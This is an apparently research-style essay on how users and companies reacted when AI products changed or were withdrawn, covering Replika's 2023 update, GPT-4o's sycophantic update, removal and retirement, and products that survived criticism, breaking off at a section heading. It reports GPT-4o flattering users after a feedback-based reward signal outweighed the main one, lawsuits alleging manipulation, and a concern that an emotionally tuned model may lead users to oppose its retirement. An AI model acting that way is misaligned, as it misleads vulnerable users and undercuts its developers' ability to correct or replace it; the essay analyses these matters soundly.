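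### Why an update can feel like a loss

In a companion app, the way the companion talks is the product. Someone who dislikes the new version of a word processor still has their documents. But if the company behind a companion app swaps the language model or adds a filter, the companion keeps its name, picture and past chats but answers differently, and users may feel they are talking to someone else.

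De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, call this identity discontinuity. They draw on earlier experiments in which people relied mainly on morality and personality, and less on memories, to judge whether someone was still the same person. This would explain why saved chats give users little comfort.

Users also cannot take a companion to a competitor, because they cannot export the company's model. Lai's (2026) study of the protests over GPT-4o, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that people who see a companion this way put pressure on the company because they cannot switch to another service.

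### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika had about 2.5 million active users, and roughly half had a romantic relationship with their companion. Basic conversation was free, and a subscription ($19.99 a month or $299.99 for life) let users make the companion a partner or spouse and engage in erotic role-play with it.

On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, so companions that had previously engaged in it now replied "let's change the subject".

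The Italian order can't fully explain the removal, though De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to it. The order concerned the data of people in Italy and did not require Luka to end role-play for adults elsewhere, and better age checks might have met the complaint about minors. Outside Italy, the removal therefore counts as a lawful withdrawal, though the app's legality remained contested, and in 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million. Luka may have feared that other regulators would follow, or it may have used the order to drop a feature it already considered a liability. Users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last.

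On Reddit, users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, including the role-play. Reuters reported that the chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told users this was the only way to make up for their loss. Her explanation is good evidence that the protest caused the restoration. Newer customers did not get the feature, so Luka restored existing relationships without starting more of the same kind, and limited the concession to the people who were asking for refunds.

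### How De Freitas and colleagues studied the update

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, and used software to classify the mood of each. Before 3 February the forums received about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards they received 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day, and the share of negative posts stayed high for nearly a month.

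That share rose by 11 percentage points in 2023, but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. The effect size, *d*, was 1.84. It measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321, and posts with phrases that suggest mental distress rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total.

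Some of the alarm in these figures may have been fear that the whole app would close, because the order and the update fell on the same day in the analysis. The software also made mistakes. The researchers read 100 posts it had classed as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the companion and 40 to losing the companion altogether. Of 100 posts it had classed as describing serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly described a struggle, and 32 blamed the changes.

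Forum posts cannot prove that an update causes distress, so the researchers also ran two experiments, with 320 and 302 users of companion apps. Each participant imagined a randomly assigned update, then rated how much they would mourn the old companion.

| Imagined update | Experiment | Average mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | First | 8 |
| No change, but users may go back to the old version | First | 16 |
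| The companion turns cold | First | 51 |
| The companion turns cold, but users may go back | First | 39 |
| No change | Second | 14 |
| The companion understands language better | Second | 21 |
| The companion can talk to thousands of users and loves 600 of them | Second | 40 |

The chance to go back reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold by about 12 points (*d* = 0.44), but most of the loss remained. When nothing had changed, the offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. The second experiment is relevant to GPT-4o because participants agreed that the companion had become more capable but still mourned the old one. The effect was small when only its language improved (*d* = 0.36) and large when its new abilities intruded on the relationship (*d* = 1.01). People imagining an update may misjudge how they would feel, so the experiments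 are better evidence for comparing changes than for measuring how much each one hurts.

Two surveys measured how attached users were to Replika. In one, 101 users rated the companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. In the other, 120 users rated how much they would mourn its loss at 64 out of 100, against 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. The researchers recruited both groups from Replika's own communities, the second with help from its chief executive. The respondents were therefore its keenest customers, who are also the people most likely to organise a protest.

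### April 2025: OpenAI rolls back a flattering update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 as a general-purpose model, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). But people used it for emotional support, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows that this trend was detectable on Reddit by October 2024.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During part of its training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other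 changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

An invented example shows how the weights matter. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10 percent of the total score, the candid reply wins by 0.67 to 0.54. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.58, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

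Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none of them named flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It had no test for flattery then, and the trial was unlikely to reveal any because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences, much the same kind of evidence that had helped to cause the fault.

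Complaints spread over the weekend, and on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It said it had acted on internal signals as well as user feedback, so public mockery was only part of the cause. The decision was also easy because the old version was ready and hardly anyone could have grown attached to the new one in three days. OpenAI promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the measurements looked good.

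### August 2025: GPT-4o disappears and returns

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Wu notes that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Willison (2025) notes that developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

Users complained to Sam Altman in a question session on Reddit, and he answered "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He promised to bring the model back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to watch how much they used it. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August it was available by default on every paid plan, and that Altman had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath (2025) in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that not keeping it for a transition period was "a miss". According to Platformer's *Three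 big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on.

These statements leave little doubt that the protest caused the reversal. But some of the anger was about a fault in GPT-5. The component that chose between its faster and slower versions broke on the first day, which made the model seem "way dumber", according to a post by Altman that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI evidently accepted that people wanted the old model for its own sake, because it fixed the fault and still restored GPT-4o, though only for paying users.

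Lai collected all 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers sorted them by hand into ten categories and agreed closely. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6 percent did both. One user in the second group called the loss a "huge blow to business". Most posts fitted none of the categories.

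Lai also tested whether the lack of choice had turned private grievances into collective demands. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 percent also used the language of rights, such as consent or users' voice, against 15 percent of the others. The proportion was 52 percent among posts with words like "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Grief was not linked to the language of rights in this way. The association may partly reflect vocabulary, since writing about force is already close to writing about rights. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, so the findings apply to the campaigners, not to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

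A larger Reddit study, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), compares the mood of 668,063 posts from 20 forums about AI systems before and after each model's release. It describes a backlash after GPT-5 and a recovery after GPT-5.1, released three months later. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent by late 2025, so the GPT-5 launch was a low point in a longer decline.

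### February 2026: the retirement that held

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. The company said it had used user feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

Campaigners threatened to cancel subscriptions, and some users in China, who need VPNs to reach ChatGPT because the country blocks it, wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that over 21,000 people had signed the main petition by the week of the shutdown. OpenAI made no concession to individual subscribers, but it let business and education customers use GPT-4o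 inside custom assistants until 3 April.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None for most users | 15 days |
| Use of GPT-4o | ChatGPT's default model until that day | 0.1 percent of users a day |
| Replacement | GPT-5, new and faulty on its first day | GPT-5.2, with settings for tone |
| Wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT | None | Several, some naming GPT-4o |
| Outcome | Restored to paying users within days | Retired |

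The collapse in use probably mattered most. In August OpenAI had changed the product for everyone at once, including people who relied on GPT-4o for work and had never thought about which model they were using. By January most of them had moved on, leaving a committed minority. OpenAI then applied the test Altman had announced in August, that usage would decide how long the model stayed.

Campaigners disputed the 0.1 percent figure. In a petition of 2 February, they objected that ChatGPT had kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The objection about free users was fair, because the figure counted them. If 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid for it, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those able to choose the model. Either share is small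 but can still represent many people. ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency* put the number at about 800,000.

The notice was a smaller difference than it seems. Fifteen days is hardly "plenty" of notice, and some users told TechRadar, in *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life*, that the retirement felt like a broken promise. In May 2026 OpenAI gave longer notice, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its release notes, though it has not said that the GPT-4o protests were the reason. Still, the 15 days gave people time to say goodbye and save their chats, which many had complained they could not do in August.

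The lawsuits' influence on OpenAI is harder to judge. Adam Raine's parents sued two weeks after the company had restored GPT-4o. On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more cases on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please. OpenAI's retirement notice did not mention the lawsuits or their allegations.

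On 18 November, twelve days after the seven lawsuits, OpenAI told developers that it would remove the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Despite the suspicious timing, this may have been routine housekeeping, since the company had announced the end of an unrelated coding model the day before. It also kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for three months after the lawsuits, and kept other versions in the API for longer. A company acting mainly out of fear of the model would have moved faster. The lawsuits probably did more to rule out a second restoration than to cause the removal, since bringing the model back would have meant defending that choice in court.

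### The protest after the retirement

Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Besides citing the value of long use, people argued that the replacements were inadequate and that OpenAI had made its decisions unfairly. Few people who were glad to see GPT-4o go would use the hashtag, so the posts show the movement's arguments but not how popular they were.

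On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with several hundred paper cranes. QbitAI reported that the main petition had 23,930 signatures by October, about 3 percent of the number of users ContentGrip estimated were affected. The campaigners' demands have become more modest. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it, or failing that, to promise not to delete them. OpenAI has not replied.

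The coalition argued that publishing the model's weights would be safe because OpenAI's own assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous behaviour. But the same assessment rated persuasion, the category closest to what the families allege, a medium risk. OpenAI also could not withdraw or correct copies of the weights on people's own computers. Developers will lose the remaining versions in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

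OpenAI faces objections to another removal. On 10 November 2026 it announced that ChatGPT's older voice modes would end on 11 December, and users started the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), which describes the voices by personality, such as "Easygoing and versatile".

### Whether keeping the model harmed people

The case for retiring GPT-4o is that the warmth users missed was dangerous to some of them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, as Willison noted. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post. No court has ruled on whether the model contributed to any of the deaths. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, though their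 suits are about much more than GPT-4o (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. On this view, a large protest doesn't prove that a model is good for people. The argument is plausible, but taken too far it would dismiss the views of every satisfied customer. Deciding whether protests reflect benefit or harmful attachment would require evidence of how people fared with and without the model, but Lai and Wu counted posts and did not track users' health.

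Some users probably benefited. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. She also expected some to grieve the loss. Users in Lai's sample credited GPT-4o with easing their anxiety and depression, but their accounts, though sincere, cannot show how they would have fared without it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes the campaigners' claim that the newer models had lost their empathy. Even if the paper is right, the replacements were not equivalent, since OpenAI accepted that people preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

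In September 2025 OpenAI tried to compromise by keeping GPT-4o but switching sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model partway through. After users noticed, Turley confirmed the practice and defended it as a safety measure. Campaigners objected that OpenAI was passing off another model as GPT-4o, but the company continued. The conversations OpenAI considered riskiest were often the ones that attached users valued most, so no filter could satisfy both the company and those users.

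Removing a companion carries its own risk, as the hotline links on the Replika forums showed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) uses the psychology of grief to propose gentler ways of ending such relationships, and Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists. QbitAI reported that Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. Storing weights costs little, but running an old model takes computers that could serve newer ones. Continuing to run GPT-4o would also have kept it available to the users whom the lawsuits describe as its victims.

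## Products that met similar objections and stayed

The cases so far are all withdrawals, so they cannot show on their own what makes withdrawal likely. For example, Galactica, Tessa, Google Earth's image tool and Gemma were all free to try, but many free products drew similar criticism and stayed available.

A list of withdrawn AI products can't show what predicted withdrawal unless it is compared with the criticised products that stayed on the market. Suppose companies withdrew 20 products after public criticism, 16 of them free, and kept another 100 criticised products. If 80 of those 100 were free, companies withdrew one in six free products (16 of 96) and one in six paid ones (4 of 24), so being free made no difference. If only 20 were free, companies withdrew 44 percent of free products (16 of 36) and 5 percent of paid ones (4 of 84).

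Johnson and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because 16 of their 40 contested systems were still in use when they wrote. They found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. However, they chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so their abandonment rate of 24 in 40 does not apply to criticised products in general. They also counted a system as abandoned if one customer had dropped it. This includes the predictive policing program PredPol, although dozens of American cities had contracts with its maker when Palo Alto cancelled.

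Another approach is to compare a withdrawn product with one that drew similar complaints and stayed. The two products always differ in more than one way, and the survivors below are famous, unlike most criticised products. These comparisons can still rule out explanations that would have predicted the wrong outcome.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta closed the Galactica demo. Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented references. Within a week Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong but looked right. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023. That June a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up.

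OpenAI did not withdraw ChatGPT over these objections. It suspended the service in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, but only after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. New York City's public schools lifted their ban on ChatGPT in May 2023. By October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million users a week.

The most likely reason ChatGPT stayed online and Galactica did not is that OpenAI promised less than Meta. OpenAI's launch announcement warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and Sam Altman wrote in December that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. Meta also warned Galactica's users, but it promised them papers with references. The audiences differed accordingly. A million people signed up for ChatGPT in five days, and many of them wanted a poem or a polite email, where a factual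 error does little harm. Galactica's users included experts who could spot a false citation in their own field.

ChatGPT and Galactica are a poor match because both the products and their makers' reputations differed. OpenAI had used people's ratings to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which Meta had not done with Galactica, so ChatGPT may have survived partly because it was better. Yann LeCun argued in January 2023 that Google and Meta had more to lose than a start-up from releasing systems that make things up. Meta had already spent years answering complaints about misinformation on Facebook.

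### The three firms that left police work and Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software finds matching photos that the company copied from websites and social media. Its collection had reached 60 billion images by early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*, and the company now advertises more than 70 billion.

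Clearview faced at least as much hostility in 2020 as Amazon did, and it gave up some customers. In May, while fighting a lawsuit under the Illinois biometric law, it committed to cancelling all its accounts with private companies, as EPIC's *Under Scrutiny, Clearview Plans to Cancel Accounts With Private Companies* (2020) reported. In July it left Canada, where four privacy authorities were investigating it. Its only remaining client there was the national police force, according to Alberta OIPC's *Clearview AI Ceases Offering Its Facial Recognition Technology in Canada* (2020). A 2022 settlement with the ACLU permanently barred it from offering its database to most private businesses in the United States. But it kept selling to American police, which IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had said they would not do.

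European regulators have ruled that Clearview's database is illegal. The Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million and issued four orders, with further penalties if the violations continued, according to the EDPB, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* puts its European fines at about €100 million. Pi and colleagues found that Clearview had largely avoided paying, because it has no office in the EU and argues that European law does not apply to it. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers to test whether prosecution would work after fines had failed, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

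Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, then gave Clearview permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). A year later, Clearview was still arguing that its software does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

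Meanwhile Clearview AI's American government business has grown. In September 2025 ICE, the deportation agency, placed an order for $3.75 million that could rise to $9.2 million, according to the federal spending record, USAspending (2025). The record lists the order's purposes as identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases and people who assault officers. US Customs and Border Protection signed a $225,000 contract in February 2026 for "tactical targeting", according to BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was also using the software.

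The most likely difference is money. In early 2025 Clearview was not yet profitable and had annual recurring revenue of $16 million. The first instalment from ICE alone equalled nearly a quarter of that. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid Amazon about $7 a month for its face searches. Amazon could drop such customers with almost no loss of revenue, but Clearview sells little besides face searches.

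The European rulings put Clearview's lawfulness in dispute, while the other products compared here were lawful. Clearview also faced an objection that Amazon did not, because it had taken people's photographs without asking. Both differences should have made Clearview more likely to give in, which strengthens the case that money kept it going.

### Google Earth's image tool and AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, short summaries written by a language model and shown above the search results. Within two weeks people were sharing a summary that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, advice that apparently came from an old Reddit joke. Another, based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion, advised eating one small rock a day.

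Google fixed its AI search summaries and kept them. Liz Reid, the head of Search, announced more than a dozen changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts and on summaries for nonsensical questions. She also said that some of the most widely shared screenshots were fake. Google quietly showed fewer summaries as well. BrightEdge, a search-marketing firm, found them on about 7 percent of the searches it tracked at the end of June 2024. By July 2025 they had more than 2 billion monthly users. Google still removes them from some searches, as it did for some about liver tests in January 2026, after The Guardian reported misleading health advice.

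Google kept the AI summaries in Search but removed the image tool from Google Earth in about a day, even though more people rely on Search for facts. These two cases count against the idea that companies withdraw products people trust for facts. Search advertising brought Google $198 billion in 2024, and ChatGPT was threatening that income by answering questions directly, while the image tool earned nothing.

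The objections were also of different kinds, so the comparison is imperfect. A bad summary misleads the person who asked for it, and Google could prevent many of the errors by ignoring jokes. Users had asked for the false pictures in Google Earth, so Google had no similarly easy fix for them.

### Tagging in Muse Image and training on public posts

Meta removed Muse Image's tagging of Instagram accounts after three days, but it has trained AI models on public posts for years. In June 2024 it was about to extend this training to the posts of adults in the European Union. noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises the company for the whole EU. Meta called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation".

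Meta began training AI on EU users' data on 27 May 2025. It had sent users notices with a link to an objection form, and days earlier a court in Cologne had refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. A survey that noyb commissioned in Germany later found that only about 7 percent of Meta's users wanted the company to use their data this way. noyb is a party to the dispute, but the survey would have to overstate opposition greatly for a majority to be in favour. In Australia, a Meta executive conceded to a Senate inquiry in September 2024 that the company had used adults' public posts going back to 2007 and offered them no way to opt out.

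The most obvious difference is that tagging produced something people could see, a picture of a particular person that a journalist could show to that person. Nobody can point to the part of a model that came from their holiday photographs, so a complaint about training stays abstract. Training data also matters to every AI product Meta makes, while tagging was only one way of using Muse Image.

The European pause is weak evidence about public pressure. Meta stopped because a regulator asked it to and resumed once the regulator and a court allowed it, and public opinion seems to have made no difference.

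### The Friend pendant

Friend is a pendant with a microphone that listens to its wearer all day and sends comments by text message. Dupré's *New Yorkers Are Defacing This AI Startup's Million-Dollar Ad Campaign* reports that Friend's maker spent more than $1 million on advertising in the New York subway in September 2025, including over 11,000 posters in the cars. The posters promised a companion who would never cancel dinner. Within days riders had written "Surveillance capitalism" and "Get real friends" on them.

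The founder, Avi Schiffmann, who was 22, said he had left white space on the posters to invite the defacement. He posed in front of the defaced posters for The Atlantic, Futurism reported. But he also admitted he hadn't been sure it would happen, Roytburg (2025) reported in *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about*, so the plan may have become clearer afterwards.

The hostility brought attention. Strangers stopped Roytburg three times in two weeks to ask about the necklace. It is much less clear whether the hostility brought sales. By early October the company had sold about 3,000 pendants for a little under $400,000 and had shipped only 1,000 of them. The campaign had cost more than $330 for each pendant sold by then, and the pendant's price was $129. The $330 figure is rough because some of those sales came before the posters and more may have followed later.

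On 30 July 2026 the company released a second version, which can talk back through a speaker, for $249. Popa (2026) reports in *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* that the privacy objections were the same as before. Schiffmann's only change in response to criticism had been to make the pendant's personality blander after complaints that it was rude. He told Roytburg that he had "lobotomized" it. He also kept it off the European market to avoid regulation there.

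No withdrawn product in this comparison closely matches Friend. The nearest is FoloToy's teddy bear, which also talked to its owner, but the complaint about it was that it was dangerous to children, and OpenAI could cut off the bear's access to its language model.

### Three explanations

Importance to revenue, the distance between buyers and critics, and the product's promise could each explain why these five survived.

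| Product that stayed | Important to revenue? | Buyers far from the critics? | Modest promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Not at launch, very much so later | No, users themselves found the errors | Yes |
| Clearview AI | Yes, nearly all of it | Yes, police buy it and the people it searches object | No, it offers to identify strangers |
| AI Overviews | Yes, it protects search advertising | No, searchers mocked it | No, people search to learn facts |
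| Meta's training on posts | Indirectly, through all its AI products | Partly, since advertisers pay and users object | Not applicable, since nobody buys training |
| Friend | Yes, the only product | Yes, few subway riders were customers | No, it offers friendship |

Revenue best fits the pattern of which products stayed. It also fits Ring, which dropped its partnership with Flock but kept Search Party, the feature it had just advertised. Pi and colleagues similarly found, in the 43 disputes they studied, that an organisation's costs and alternatives can matter at least as much as a protest's visibility. Staff protests helped end Google's work on Project Maven for the Pentagon in 2018, but they failed to end Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government in which Google had agreed not to withdraw its services.

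Explaining a product's survival by its importance to the company can become circular, because anything a company refuses to give up can be called important after the fact. For Clearview and Google Search, income figures from before or during the dispute show that the products were important. ChatGPT is harder to explain this way because it was free at first, and OpenAI did not sell subscriptions until February 2023. In its first weeks, the company could at most hope for revenue from it. By the time the lawyers' invented cases reached a judge, OpenAI had paying customers to protect.

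The buyer's distance from the critics explains Clearview's survival only if it is measured across the whole company, not just one product. Amazon also sold face matching to the police, and the people affected were just as far from the buyer, but Amazon had shoppers, engineers and shareholders who could object, while Clearview had almost none. Secrecy also distanced Clearview from critics. Johnson and colleagues note that the New York police used Clearview for months before the public knew, and Pi and colleagues note that the department at first denied any institutional relationship with the company. The explanation also fits Friend, since Schiffmann adjusted the product for his customers and enjoyed everyone else's anger. It doesn't explain the outcomes at Google, whose users could complain about both products, or at Meta, whose advertisers paid for both.

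Only the first pair supports the promise explanation. Clearview makes the same promise to police that Amazon did, and its promise is more ambitious in practice because its database includes people the police have never arrested. That promise may even protect the company. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) announced in October that an operation on Long Island had located 34 missing children and teenagers. The press release cannot show how many of them the police would have found without the software, but it gives officials a reason to keep buying it, which Galactica's defenders never had for their product.

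## Which features went with withdrawal

Five surviving products are too few to show that revenue decides what companies keep. Four research teams have compiled larger sets of disputed AI systems, and sociologists have spent decades studying when companies give in to protest. Few of the cases they studied are lawful withdrawals by companies, but the research shows which explanations hold up beyond the famous examples.

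### Four collections of disputed systems

Johnson and colleagues describe six phases of abandonment: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People learn that a system exists or does harm. Critics then gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the owner, who decides what to do and may wind the system down. Oregon's human services department, for example, spent four years piloting an algorithm that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press report, which had led a US senator to ask about racial bias. The phases don't explain why some disputes end in withdrawal and others don't, since critics of ChatGPT and Clearview AI also found faults, publicised them and argued with the owners.

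The seven factors in the same paper are more useful: whether the affected people use the system themselves, what the owner hopes to gain from it, how much else depends on it, whether the public knows about it, whether outsiders can test it, how visible the criticism is, and how ready regulators are to act. Johnson and colleagues identified the factors by comparing systems that owners dropped within days with systems that took them months or years to drop, so the factors are mainly evidence about how quickly owners drop a system.

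Stand-alone chatbots were much easier to drop than algorithms inside a bureaucracy. When courts struck down formulas for allocating home care, officials had to work out a new process in a hurry. Owners who dealt with a complaint in private were also less likely to fix or drop the system. Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for some people with darker skin, but the company didn't respond until a tweet about it went viral. It then invited the man who posted it to a call, which reassured him but left everyone else unaware of what Zoom had promised.

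Pi and colleagues started with 296 search results from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures. They added Johnson's 40 cases, press reports, and 48 cases that Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined in *From Incidents to Insights*. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates and kept 43. The collections overlap, so agreement between two of them about Tessa or Lee-Luda is based on the same events and adds little evidence.

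Pi and colleagues identified five factors: tangible harm with a clear culprit, allies and publicity, the owner's costs and alternatives, the power to enforce a decision, and the way critics frame their demand. In four disputes, the harm was immediate, the blame was clear and the owner had a cheap alternative. All four ended within a year. They concerned Tessa, Lee-Luda, the algorithm that Stanford University used to allocate its first COVID-19 vaccines, and the one that set British pupils' A-level grades in 2020, which exam boards replaced with teachers' assessments.

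Three other disputes had allies and publicity but stalled: those over facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, Google's Nimbus contract with Israel, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The harm was largely in the future, and each demand threatened something the owner considered essential. Pi and colleagues conclude that a surplus of one factor can't make up for the lack of another. Plaintiffs in an Idaho lawsuit over a formula for disabled people's care budgets won a promise of a replacement in 2017, but the state had not fully introduced it by 2026.

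Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. The database's editors had tagged 48 incidents as having a response, a label they meant for public statements by the organisation responsible. But of the 163 reports with this tag, only five were such statements. Most of the rest recorded reactions from victims, parents or legislators, or quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist had contacted. The tags therefore can't show how often companies answer their critics, let alone how often they withdraw a product.

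A company's response may depend on who is harmed or complains. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay insulted users in 2016, but when one of its systems harmed another organisation, it began a formal inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative, and the database relies on English-language news and a few prolific contributors. The pattern fits the case of Gemma, which Google removed from a website within days of a senator's letter.

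*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned, based on searches of press and official documents and on questions to experts in several countries. Of these cases, 31 involved systems already in use, and 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers counted as pre-emptive. The reasons for these decisions overlap, with an average of 2.4 per system.

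| Reason for cancelling | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Official doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical press investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action, including new local bans | 19 | 31% |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
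| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 | 5% |

Because every system on the list was withdrawn, the counts can't show whether protest or press coverage was rarer among the systems that governments kept. Bad publicity didn't always end a system quickly. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years despite reviews, lawsuits and news reports about people it had wrongly accused.

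### When companies give in to boycotts

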